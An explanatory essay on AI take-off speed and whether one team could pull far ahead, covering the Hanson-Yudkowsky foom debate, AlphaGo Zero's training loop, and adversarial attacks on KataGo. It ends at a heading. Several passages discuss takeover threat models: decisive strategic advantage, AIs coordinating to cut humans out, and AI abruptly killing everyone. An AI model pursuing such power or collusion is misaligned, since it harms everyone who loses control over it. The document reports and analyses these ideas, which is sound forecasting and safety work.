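# Fast take-off from a training loop: could one small team get far ahead of everyone else?

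## The question and the terms it needs

Some AI systems improve by training on their own output. The system uses extra computation to find better answers than its first guesses, its developers train it to give those better answers immediately, and the cycle repeats. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, used this method to go from random moves to superhuman play at the board game Go in a few days. AI forecasters have disagreed since then about whether general ability, meaning skill across most of the work people do, could rise in the same way, and about who would have it if it did.

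Suppose a team of a few dozen people finds a training loop of this kind that works for general ability. How far ahead can the team get before others follow? If rivals copy the method within weeks, the team has a good product and some well-known papers. If they need years, and the system keeps improving throughout, the team may end up with more ability than the rest of the world combined.

The question took its present shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.) Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny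 chance. He put the probability that a single AI, written by programmers, would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. They still disagreed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for faster and more concentrated progress, because one lab with a simple design had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and surpassed it after three days of training. Hanson replied that one more good tool for narrow tasks was very little evidence about general ability.

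### What a training loop is, and what it runs on

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. It takes an input such as a Go position or a sentence, coded as numbers, and multiplies and adds to produce an output, such as a probability for each possible next move or next word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function. A program compares the network's output with a target, works out which small change to each number would bring the output closer, makes all the changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

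People can supply the targets, as when developers train a Go network on the moves of expert players. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things without being given the right answer and receives a score, such as a win or a loss. Training then makes the choices that led to good scores more likely.

A training loop trains a system on improved versions of its own answers. In the improvement step, the system uses extra calculation to find answers better than its first guess, perhaps by searching many moves ahead or by making many attempts and keeping those that score best. In the imitation step, developers train the network to give those improved answers directly. The new network then repeats the improvement step, where the same amount of extra calculation tends to produce even better answers because it starts from better guesses.

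People learn mental arithmetic in much this way. Someone works out 17 × 24 slowly on paper, practises until they can give the answer, 408, immediately, and can then use products of that size as single steps in a longer calculation. The method stalls if working slowly is no more accurate than guessing quickly, or if nobody can tell which of two answers is better.

All of this requires compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train a model, run it or test research ideas. A lab looking for a better training method has to try many bad ones, and each trial occupies chips.

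Two labs with the same chips can still get very different results, because one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for this: the more efficient method reaches a given level of ability with less calculation. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* uses this product, effective compute, as its basic quantity and treats an AI's capability as depending on how much of it went into training. A lab with 10,000 chips and a method four times as efficient as the usual one is level with a rival that runs the usual method on 40,000 of the same chips for the same time. A small team with a new training loop has its advantage in the second factor, the efficiency of its method. Rivals can close the gap by learning the method, or offset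 it for a while by buying more hardware.

### How fast, and for how many

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast take-off is one so quick that weaker systems have not already transformed the world before it. A slow take-off, to which Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, has given a more exact meaning, is one in which weaker systems have visibly done so. A local take-off is one whose gains stay with one team or lab instead of spreading through the field. (If the gains are "contained within one lab", rivals do not share them. The lab may or may not have the system under secure control.)

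Speed and locality are separate matters, although people often argue about them as one. Every combination is possible:

| | Gains stay with one team | Gains spread through the field |
|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off | One lab's system shoots ahead before anything weaker has changed much, and rivals cannot copy the method in time | The crucial method leaks, or several labs find it together, and many systems shoot ahead at once |
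| Slow take-off | AI remakes the economy over some years, while one lab keeps its discoveries to itself and stays in front | AI remakes the economy over some years, while trade and copying keep many labs close together |

People have taken all four combinations seriously. Yudkowsky chiefly expected the top left in 2008, but also wrote of fearing "nonlocal" fooms, in which many AIs rise together and coordinate to cut humans out. The bottom right resembles the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes that view and argues that the bottom left is possible. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of the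 key arguments. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates that argument in a better form, explains the flaw, and revises Kokotajlo's overall view accordingly. The bottom left remains coherent even if that argument fails.

The distinction came up early in the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. One of Hanson's posts listed fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, including unequal resources, leaks of information and how much past wins help with the next one. Yudkowsky complained that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Near the end of the exchange, Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and outsiders noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

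The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given lead creates. A lab's lead is the time, in months or years, that a rival needs to reach what the leading lab can do now. If ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every T months, a lead of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a six-month lead and a doubling time of two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. With the same lead and a doubling time of one month, it is 64 times as capable. The rival is six months behind in both cases, but only in the second would people say the leader was far ahead.

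The source of the growth also matters. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a software feedback loop would by default concentrate power in one company or country. In this loop, AI improves the algorithms that make AI while the stock of chips stays fixed, so nobody outside needs to contribute anything. If AI has to speed up the whole chain, including chip design, chip factories and the industries that supply them, Forethought expects the gains to spread across many countries. This growth would start more gradually, though it could become very fast later.

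### What "slow" measures

Christiano proposed his test in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Under this test, take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Christiano expects the world to spend some time at the intermediate pace, although according to the same post he gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

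The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, the test would be met automatically as long as the economy wasn't shrinking, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year span in which output at least doubles.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a worked example that shows roughly where the line between slow and fast falls. Suppose that AI can stand in for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference,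 so the take-off narrowly counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only half of human output. The total is then 1.5, up from about 1.0 four years earlier. Even with some human growth added, it has not doubled over those four years, so the take-off counts as fast.

So AI output can triple every year in a "slow" take-off.

History gives little help in deciding which kind to expect. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Even the Industrial Revolution does not qualify, so it counts as slow by this standard.

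The word "slow" can mislead readers into thinking there is plenty of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did use it for duration. AI Impacts reports that on his scale a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A take-off that Christiano calls slow could fall well within Bostrom's moderate range. The blogger Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, suspects that a smooth take-off would on average arrive at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI would help to build more AI throughout, whereas in an abrupt take-off it contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

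Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about Christiano's related claim that in a slow take-off AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the date when superintelligence comes within reach, and that this date depends on which view is right. He would draw the slow curve starting a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking later.

Tom Davidson, who has modelled take-off in terms of compute, also regards "slow" as a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast of about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

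Another problem with Christiano's test is that it measures output, whereas take-off is a change in ability. The slide deck on the compute-centric view distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed". The two may differ a lot if regulation delays the use of new systems, or if a lab keeps its best system for internal research. Yudkowsky expects world output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, with no boom in between. Under those conditions, a single lab could be far into a take-off while the growth figures still looked normal.

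## How AlphaGo Zero learned and how far it got

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from records of human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games.

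### One round of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, f_θ, where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers. The input, s, consists of the current position, the seven positions before it, and a marker for whose turn it is. The output is a pair, (p, v). The list p contains 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The number v estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At the start, θ is random, so both outputs are useless.

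Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations in depth and mostly ignores the rest. In training, each search runs 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already examined until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the resulting value v to update the average value of every move on the path.

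At each fork along the way, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beneath that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried:

U = c_puct × P × √(total tries of all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c_puct is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

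Suppose that c_puct is 1 and the search has tried moves in some position 100 times. The network gave move A a probability of 0.50, and the search has tried it 80 times, with an average value of 0.10. Move B had a probability of only 0.05 and has been tried 4 times, with an average value of 0.30. A's total is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and B's is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the next simulation follows B. If B keeps doing well, it will soon have most of the tries.

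After the simulations, the program turns the number of tries for each move into a new list of probabilities, π. If B gets 1,200 of the 1,600 tries, this improvement step raises its probability from the network's first guess of 0.05 to 0.75. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the move with the most tries.

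The same network plays both sides until both pass, one resigns or the game reaches the maximum length of 722 moves. A program scores the board. Every position from the game then gets a label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

In the imitation step, training adjusts θ to reduce this quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the network's forecast of the winner. With v at 0.2, it is 0.64 if the player went on to win and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability in p by that move's entry in π, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p matches π. In the example, move B contributes about 2.2 to the loss, and would contribute about 0.2 if the network had given it a probability of 0.75. The third term is the sum of the squares of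 all the numbers in θ, multiplied by a small constant, c, set at 0.0001. It discourages extreme settings, which help a network to memorise particular games without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

Each training step used 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over generating the training games, which were produced in batches of 25,000. Then the process repeated.

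AlphaGo Zero still relied on some human knowledge. The program had the exact rules and a scoring procedure, and its network's layout matched the grid. In preparing the training data, the researchers used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. They had also tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, so the training times they report leave out some of the work.

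### Why the search stays ahead

The network evaluates a position without looking ahead. The search uses the same network to evaluate many later positions, where it is often easier to tell who is winning, and averages the results. For example, the network may fail to detect that one side can capture a large group in five moves, but still evaluate the position correctly after the capture. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules give the exact result. The network can therefore learn to evaluate late positions first, the search can use those evaluations to find better moves a little earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

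Search still plays better than a network trained to copy it, because each new search starts from the improved network. Direct evidence comes from MuZero, a later DeepMind program that had to learn how its games work. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) compared MuZero's play with and without search in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and found that search gave a consistent advantage throughout training. In Go, longer searches improved play by much more.

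Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently found essentially the same loop. They used the game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, then used that network to guide a new search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, although consulting the network halved its speed. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original, so one round of imitation improved the search far more than doubling the simulations did. Later in training, the networks playing without any search comfortably beat the full searches from earlier rounds.

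Anthony and colleagues also explain what determines how fast the network improves. In each round, the new network learns to imitate the search, so it can improve by at most the difference in strength between the search and the previous network. How much of that improvement it achieves depends on how well it imitates the search.

Even in games, a round of training can bring no gain. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that this method can fail to improve the network if the search doesn't try every available move from its starting position at least once. AlphaGo Zero had some protection because each search ran 1,600 simulations and had at most 362 moves to try. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities for the first move of each search, so that any move could be tried.

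### The two runs and their ratings

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. In the games Silver and colleagues published from different stages, the program captured stones greedily after three hours, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of which groups live or die, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. Human players learn ladders, which are long zigzag capturing sequences, among the first elements of the game, but the program learned them much later in its training.

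AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee had trained over several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul games, with two hours of thinking time for each side. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero improved fast, but its learning curve rose smoothly rather than in a single leap. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own announcement, that each iteration improved the system by a small amount.

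For the second run, the researchers started again from random play with a network twice as deep. It lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. They then held a tournament between this program and its predecessors, with five seconds of thinking time per move, and rated them on the Elo scale:

| Program | Best-known result | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
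| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | | No | 3,055 |

The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number based on results against other rated players. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If the stronger player leads by d points, the formula predicts this share of wins:

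expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points predicts about 76 wins in 100 games. A lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss, and each additional 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, a difference of 327 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.8175, and 10^(−0.8175) is about 0.152, so AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 1/1.152 of its games, or about 87 in 100. It won 89 when the two programs played 100 games with two hours for each side. The two-game difference could easily be chance, even though the match allowed far more thinking time than the tournament used for the ratings.

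The last row of the table shows how much the finished program still depended on search. Even after 40 days of training to imitate the search, the network was rated 2,130 points lower without it, when it simply played whichever move had the highest probability in p. That rating was still only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind's program from two years earlier, which did use search.

### Where the strength came from

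AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in both its network and its training, and Silver and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effects of the two. AlphaGo Lee used one network to choose moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. AlphaGo Zero's network was also residual, meaning each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction to the earlier layers' output. The researchers trained four networks, one for each combination of these old and new designs. All four learned from the same 2 million games, taken from the end of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, and played with the same search.

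The residual design added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks added around 600 more, even though it made the network slightly worse at predicting moves. The merged network evaluated positions more accurately and needed less computation. The researchers think it played better mainly because learning both tasks pushed it towards a description of the board that was useful for both.

Together, the two changes come to about 1,200 points, slightly more than the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. The true combined gain may differ, because the gain from one change can depend on what else is in the program. Even so, much of the improvement that seems to come from the training loop came from a better network, and the residual design was already the state of the art in image recognition.

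A second comparison tested the loop against imitating people. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games from an online Go server. This network started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it predicted the move the professional played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training.

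This is good evidence that the loop can go beyond its starting material, since the human-trained network copied its examples and had no way to improve on them. It is much weaker evidence about whether the human games were a handicap. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for that question, because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and kind of search as AlphaGo Zero. Its training started from human games, and it kept some hand-made inputs and the older practice of playing out quick games to help judge a position.

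So the loop was already in use by January 2017, in a program that had started from human play. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Master was 1,119 points above Lee, and Zero was 327 points above Master, which is less than a quarter of the total gain. The second run's longer training and deeper network may account for part of those 327 points. AlphaGo Lee's developers had already taken a step toward this loop by training its position-judging network on the results of AlphaGo's own fast games, and repeating this several times.

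After three days of training from a random start, AlphaGo Zero beat the March 2016 version of AlphaGo 100–0. That score doesn't show that most of the increase in playing strength since March 2016 had come before DeepMind removed human games from the training. Removing them made the method simpler and showed that it could work without them.

### Amplify, then imitate

Christiano drew a more general pattern from the program in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), written the day after DeepMind announced it. He describes p as a prediction of the move the program will eventually choose. Improving p also strengthens the search, so the choices p is trained to predict keep getting better.

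This description isn't specific to Go. Christiano replaces p with any fast but weak decision-maker, A. He calls the improvement step amplification, which here means using A many times to reach one better decision. The imitation step stays the same. A might be a question-answering system that breaks a hard question into parts, answers each part and combines the answers, or a system that works through a problem in many small steps while keeping notes, which amounts to thinking for longer.

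Christiano was writing about safety rather than speed, so he wanted the improvement step to preserve alignment as well as produce better answers. Roughly, this means that a system trying to do what people want should still be trying to do so after it becomes more capable. He thought that a tree search aimed at some simple real-world goal would fail this requirement, but that letting a well-disposed system think for longer might meet it. If a procedure met both requirements, the loop could in principle produce a system that was very powerful and still aligned.

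Readers raised two objections in the comments. The first was that the imitation step is not automatically safe either, since ordinary training on the improved answers might produce a network that behaves differently in unfamiliar cases. The second concerned how far the pattern extends beyond games. A game of Go ends with a winner, even when it is simulated and both players are terrible, and this keeps the network's judgements tied to reality. A system that answers questions by consulting copies of itself has no such check, and the copies may agree on something false. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

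### Chess and shogi

DeepMind next applied almost the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.) Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented the resulting program, AlphaZero, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* in December 2018. They removed the features that suited only Go. AlphaZero predicts an expected result instead of a probability of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It does not use rotations and reflections, and the newest network always generates the training games, without having to pass a test against the previous best.

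AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after two. It passed AlphaGo Lee at Go after 30 hours. Full training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go, with thousands of specialised chips generating the games.

In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 57%, equal to a lead of only about 50 Elo points, though the researchers warn that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. AlphaZero also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

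AlphaZero achieved this while examining far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 60,000 a second in chess compared with 60 million. Stockfish relied on evaluation rules that strong players and programmers had refined over decades, whereas AlphaZero used what it had learned from its own games.

The researchers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. They used the same learning method each time but started each network from random numbers, so no skill carried over from Go to chess. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says AlphaZero mastered any two-player game in which both sides can see everything, but the 2018 results cover three such games, all with exact rules and ending in a clear win or a draw.

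### What self-play missed

An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has played, and a program that learns by self-play has played only versions of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested such a program against an opponent built specifically to beat it. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which other developers had trained with a loop like AlphaZero's. The attacking program learned by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of KataGo. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see or change the numbers inside the network.

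The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often changed only one move before the capture.

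The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker was a poor Go player that even amateurs beat. It was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, and it learned to exploit one weakness in that one opponent. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost certainly beat anyone.

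People have also used the ring trick successfully against several other leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search, and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training against the improved KataGo, however, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept up the contest against later versions. Their results complete the table:

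| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | Ring | 97.3% |
| 2022, before any defence | 1,000,000 | Ring | 82% |
| 2022, before any defence | 10,000,000 | Ring | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | Ring, retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring, retrained | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | New trick with sacrificed stones | 91% |
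| May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring, retrained | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also built two defences of their own. For the first, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after less than 5% as much training computation. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that as well.

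Since the type of network was not the cause, they think self-play probably is. Both sides in a self-play game have the same blind spots. If neither side recognises that a ring of stones is in danger, neither attacks it, and the training data contain hardly any games in which the mistake matters. The loop corrects the errors that self-play exposes. In Go, this was enough to surpass every human player in ordinary games, but it left an error that a human expert could learn to exploit.

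## The case that a small team could leap far ahead

Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero within days of DeepMind's announcement, years before anyone found the ring trick. One lab, DeepMind, had quickly taken a program far beyond human strength at ordinary Go. His argument requires only that, not a flawless player, so the trick does little to weaken it.

### The argument from Go

As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson doubted in 2008 that "architecture", the basic design of a thinking system, mattered much compared with the knowledge people had built up in each field and the specialised components that many companies would make and sell to one another. AlphaGo Zero didn't fit that view. It was stronger than its predecessor, even though it used one network instead of two, a simpler search and no handcrafted features.

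DeepMind had also discarded human knowledge of Go, including the standard openings and tactics that players had worked out over centuries and experts taught to children. The program played better without it. Yudkowsky reads Hanson as arguing that such bodies of knowledge are the main barrier to rapid gains in many fields at once. In their debate, Yudkowsky had called human intelligence and accumulated skills "crap", and he thought the Go result proved him right.

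Yudkowsky next argues that if fitting AI to each task takes components from all over a market, a single lab shouldn't be able to pull far ahead of that market, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. He gives two possible reasons why others couldn't build their own version. Google had AI chips that weren't generally available, and DeepMind had people who knew how to make existing ideas, such as residual networks, work. Neither reason involves a supplier of Go components. But the residual design came from image recognition, so DeepMind did get one of its largest gains from the wider field.

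Go programs also improved fast, going in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that matches against humans were no longer interesting. In 2008, Yudkowsky based most of his case for a foom on self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so gets better at redesigning itself. AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games, but only DeepMind's researchers changed its learning algorithm, search and network layout. If people could produce such fast progress by improving and simplifying a design, something that looks like a foom doesn't need self-improvement. Yudkowsky admits that he didn't predict this and that he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

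He concedes that Go is a closed system, so a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself. But human players had the same closed system and took centuries to learn what they knew. He also grants that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI, and that people have some "special sauce" that makes them far more general. He still thinks AlphaGo Zero is evidence against Hanson's view. If progress will be slow, confined to one field at a time and dependent on a large market even after someone finds the special sauce, then progress without it shouldn't have looked like AlphaGo Zero.

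Yudkowsky then says his opponents must now make three assumptions. The first is that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a system that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. The second is that people gathered those facts slowly, through culture. The third is that AI can't absorb them quickly from people, although people absorb them from each other. He calls this combination a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thinks the world ends if it is false, and he asks everyone to watch for evidence against it.

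### How much carries over from Go

The same simple design has also worked well outside Go. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess, although a reader called gjm had sensibly argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that chess would be harder for it. The board is small, tactics dominate, and counting the pieces is a quick and fairly good way to judge who is ahead, so a fast search with a simple evaluation ought to win. After the match, gjm estimated that AlphaZero's chips performed about 5,000 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's, and that Stockfish might have gained some 240 Elo points from an equal boost, more than AlphaZero's margin over it. The estimate is crude because it treats all operations as equally useful, but it is still unclear how much of the victory came from the design and how much from the hardware.

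Language is a better test because it is much closer to general ability. In the same comments, Kokotajlo saw the AlphaGo Zero pattern again in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 used a simple, off-the-shelf kind of network and a great deal of compute, and it beat many specialised programs without extra training for their tasks. It also improved a lot on the previous version, mainly by being bigger. A year later, Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.

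AlphaGo Zero had a simple design and learned without human games. GPT-3 also had a simple design, but it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Even in Go, human knowledge was unnecessary but not harmful, since AlphaGo Master started from human games and got most of the way to AlphaGo Zero's strength.

This partly supports Yudkowsky. Language models absorb in months a large part of what people took centuries to write down, which is strong evidence against one part of the assumption he spelled out. But it does little to support the idea that one team could get far ahead, because most of that writing is available to every lab.

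The premise about learning speed is the hardest to apply beyond Go. Another commenter guessed that a serious Go player gets through about 44,000 games in a lifetime. AlphaGo Zero played over a hundred times as many in its three-day run. Other readers objected that people improve mostly by solving problems and analysing positions, which a count of games leaves out. Even so, the program evidently needed far more games than any person does, and it could play that many because simulating a game takes almost no resources.

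A learner like that is slow when each trial takes a clinical study or a growing season. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also commenting on the post, listed what makes Go convenient: the rules are fixed, the possible moves are limited, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and the winner is clear. Three days of training could replace centuries of play because Go has all of these properties, but most work has few of them.

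So the Go results don't show that a small team could find a design that does for most kinds of work what AlphaGo Zero did for one game, and that also learns well from little experience. Yudkowsky relies on much older evidence for that claim.

### From ape to human

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. Their brains have the same main parts, and the genome that specifies them is small, so the two designs can't differ by a very long list of changes. Yet humans farm, do science and fly to the moon, even though their ancestors were never selected for doing any of these things. Yudkowsky concludes that a few changes to the design of a mind can produce large gains in many kinds of ability. AI researchers might find similar changes, and the first team to do so would have an advantage over its rivals.

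In the scenario described in Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky*, the improved AI uses its advantage to find another powerful insight, rebuilds itself around it, and repeats. If the first insight is powerful enough, the AI gets far ahead in one jump. It starts out knowing almost nothing and within weeks knows more than the rest of the world put together. Hanson adds that the lead has to come entirely from insight, because every competing team also benefits from the speed of silicon and the ease of editing software.

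Hanson had his own explanation for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. As Yudkowsky reports it, a one-time change in the brain let people accumulate knowledge through culture, and that accumulation produced the rest of the difference. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, moved towards this view after reading Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. By McCluskey's account, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do better only at learning from others. McCluskey asks why, if people have a much better general-purpose brain, the advantage is so hard to see at that age. The comparison is some evidence for this view, but it isn't decisive, because a three-year-old human has more development left than a three-year-old chimpanzee.

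If Hanson is right, AI developers can't expect to repeat the human leap. Programs can already copy each other's knowledge perfectly and read everything people have written, so they have already had much or all of that gain. But the cultural account doesn't fully explain why a small change with such an enormous effect came so late and so suddenly.

*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* distinguishes two explanations for the sudden rise of human culture. The first, which it attributes to Christiano, is that a little culture would have helped chimpanzees all along, but evolution happened not to select for it. If so, the suddenness was an accident of evolution, and engineers who look for each useful step will progress more gradually. The second is that a little culture is nearly useless until an animal is close to human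 in other respects. If so, minds become much more useful past a certain point, and AI developers will meet the same jump. Nobody has tested these explanations by breeding chimpanzees for culture.

A related argument holds that AI will probably pass through the range of human ability very quickly. Grace (2015) describes the reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*: the slowest and cleverest people have almost identical brains, so human ability must occupy a narrow band among possible minds. Grace calls this argument only "superficially plausible".

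*General intelligence*, a LessWrong article, raises a possibility that would make a surprise of that kind less likely. Besides general intelligence, people have many specialised talents, such as throwing stones and outwitting each other. An AI without those talents could be weaker than a human but still far more general than a chimpanzee. If the crucial insight first appears in a system like that, other labs may notice the insight and start copying it before the AI becomes dangerous.

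### Byrnes's version: a new algorithm and very few chips

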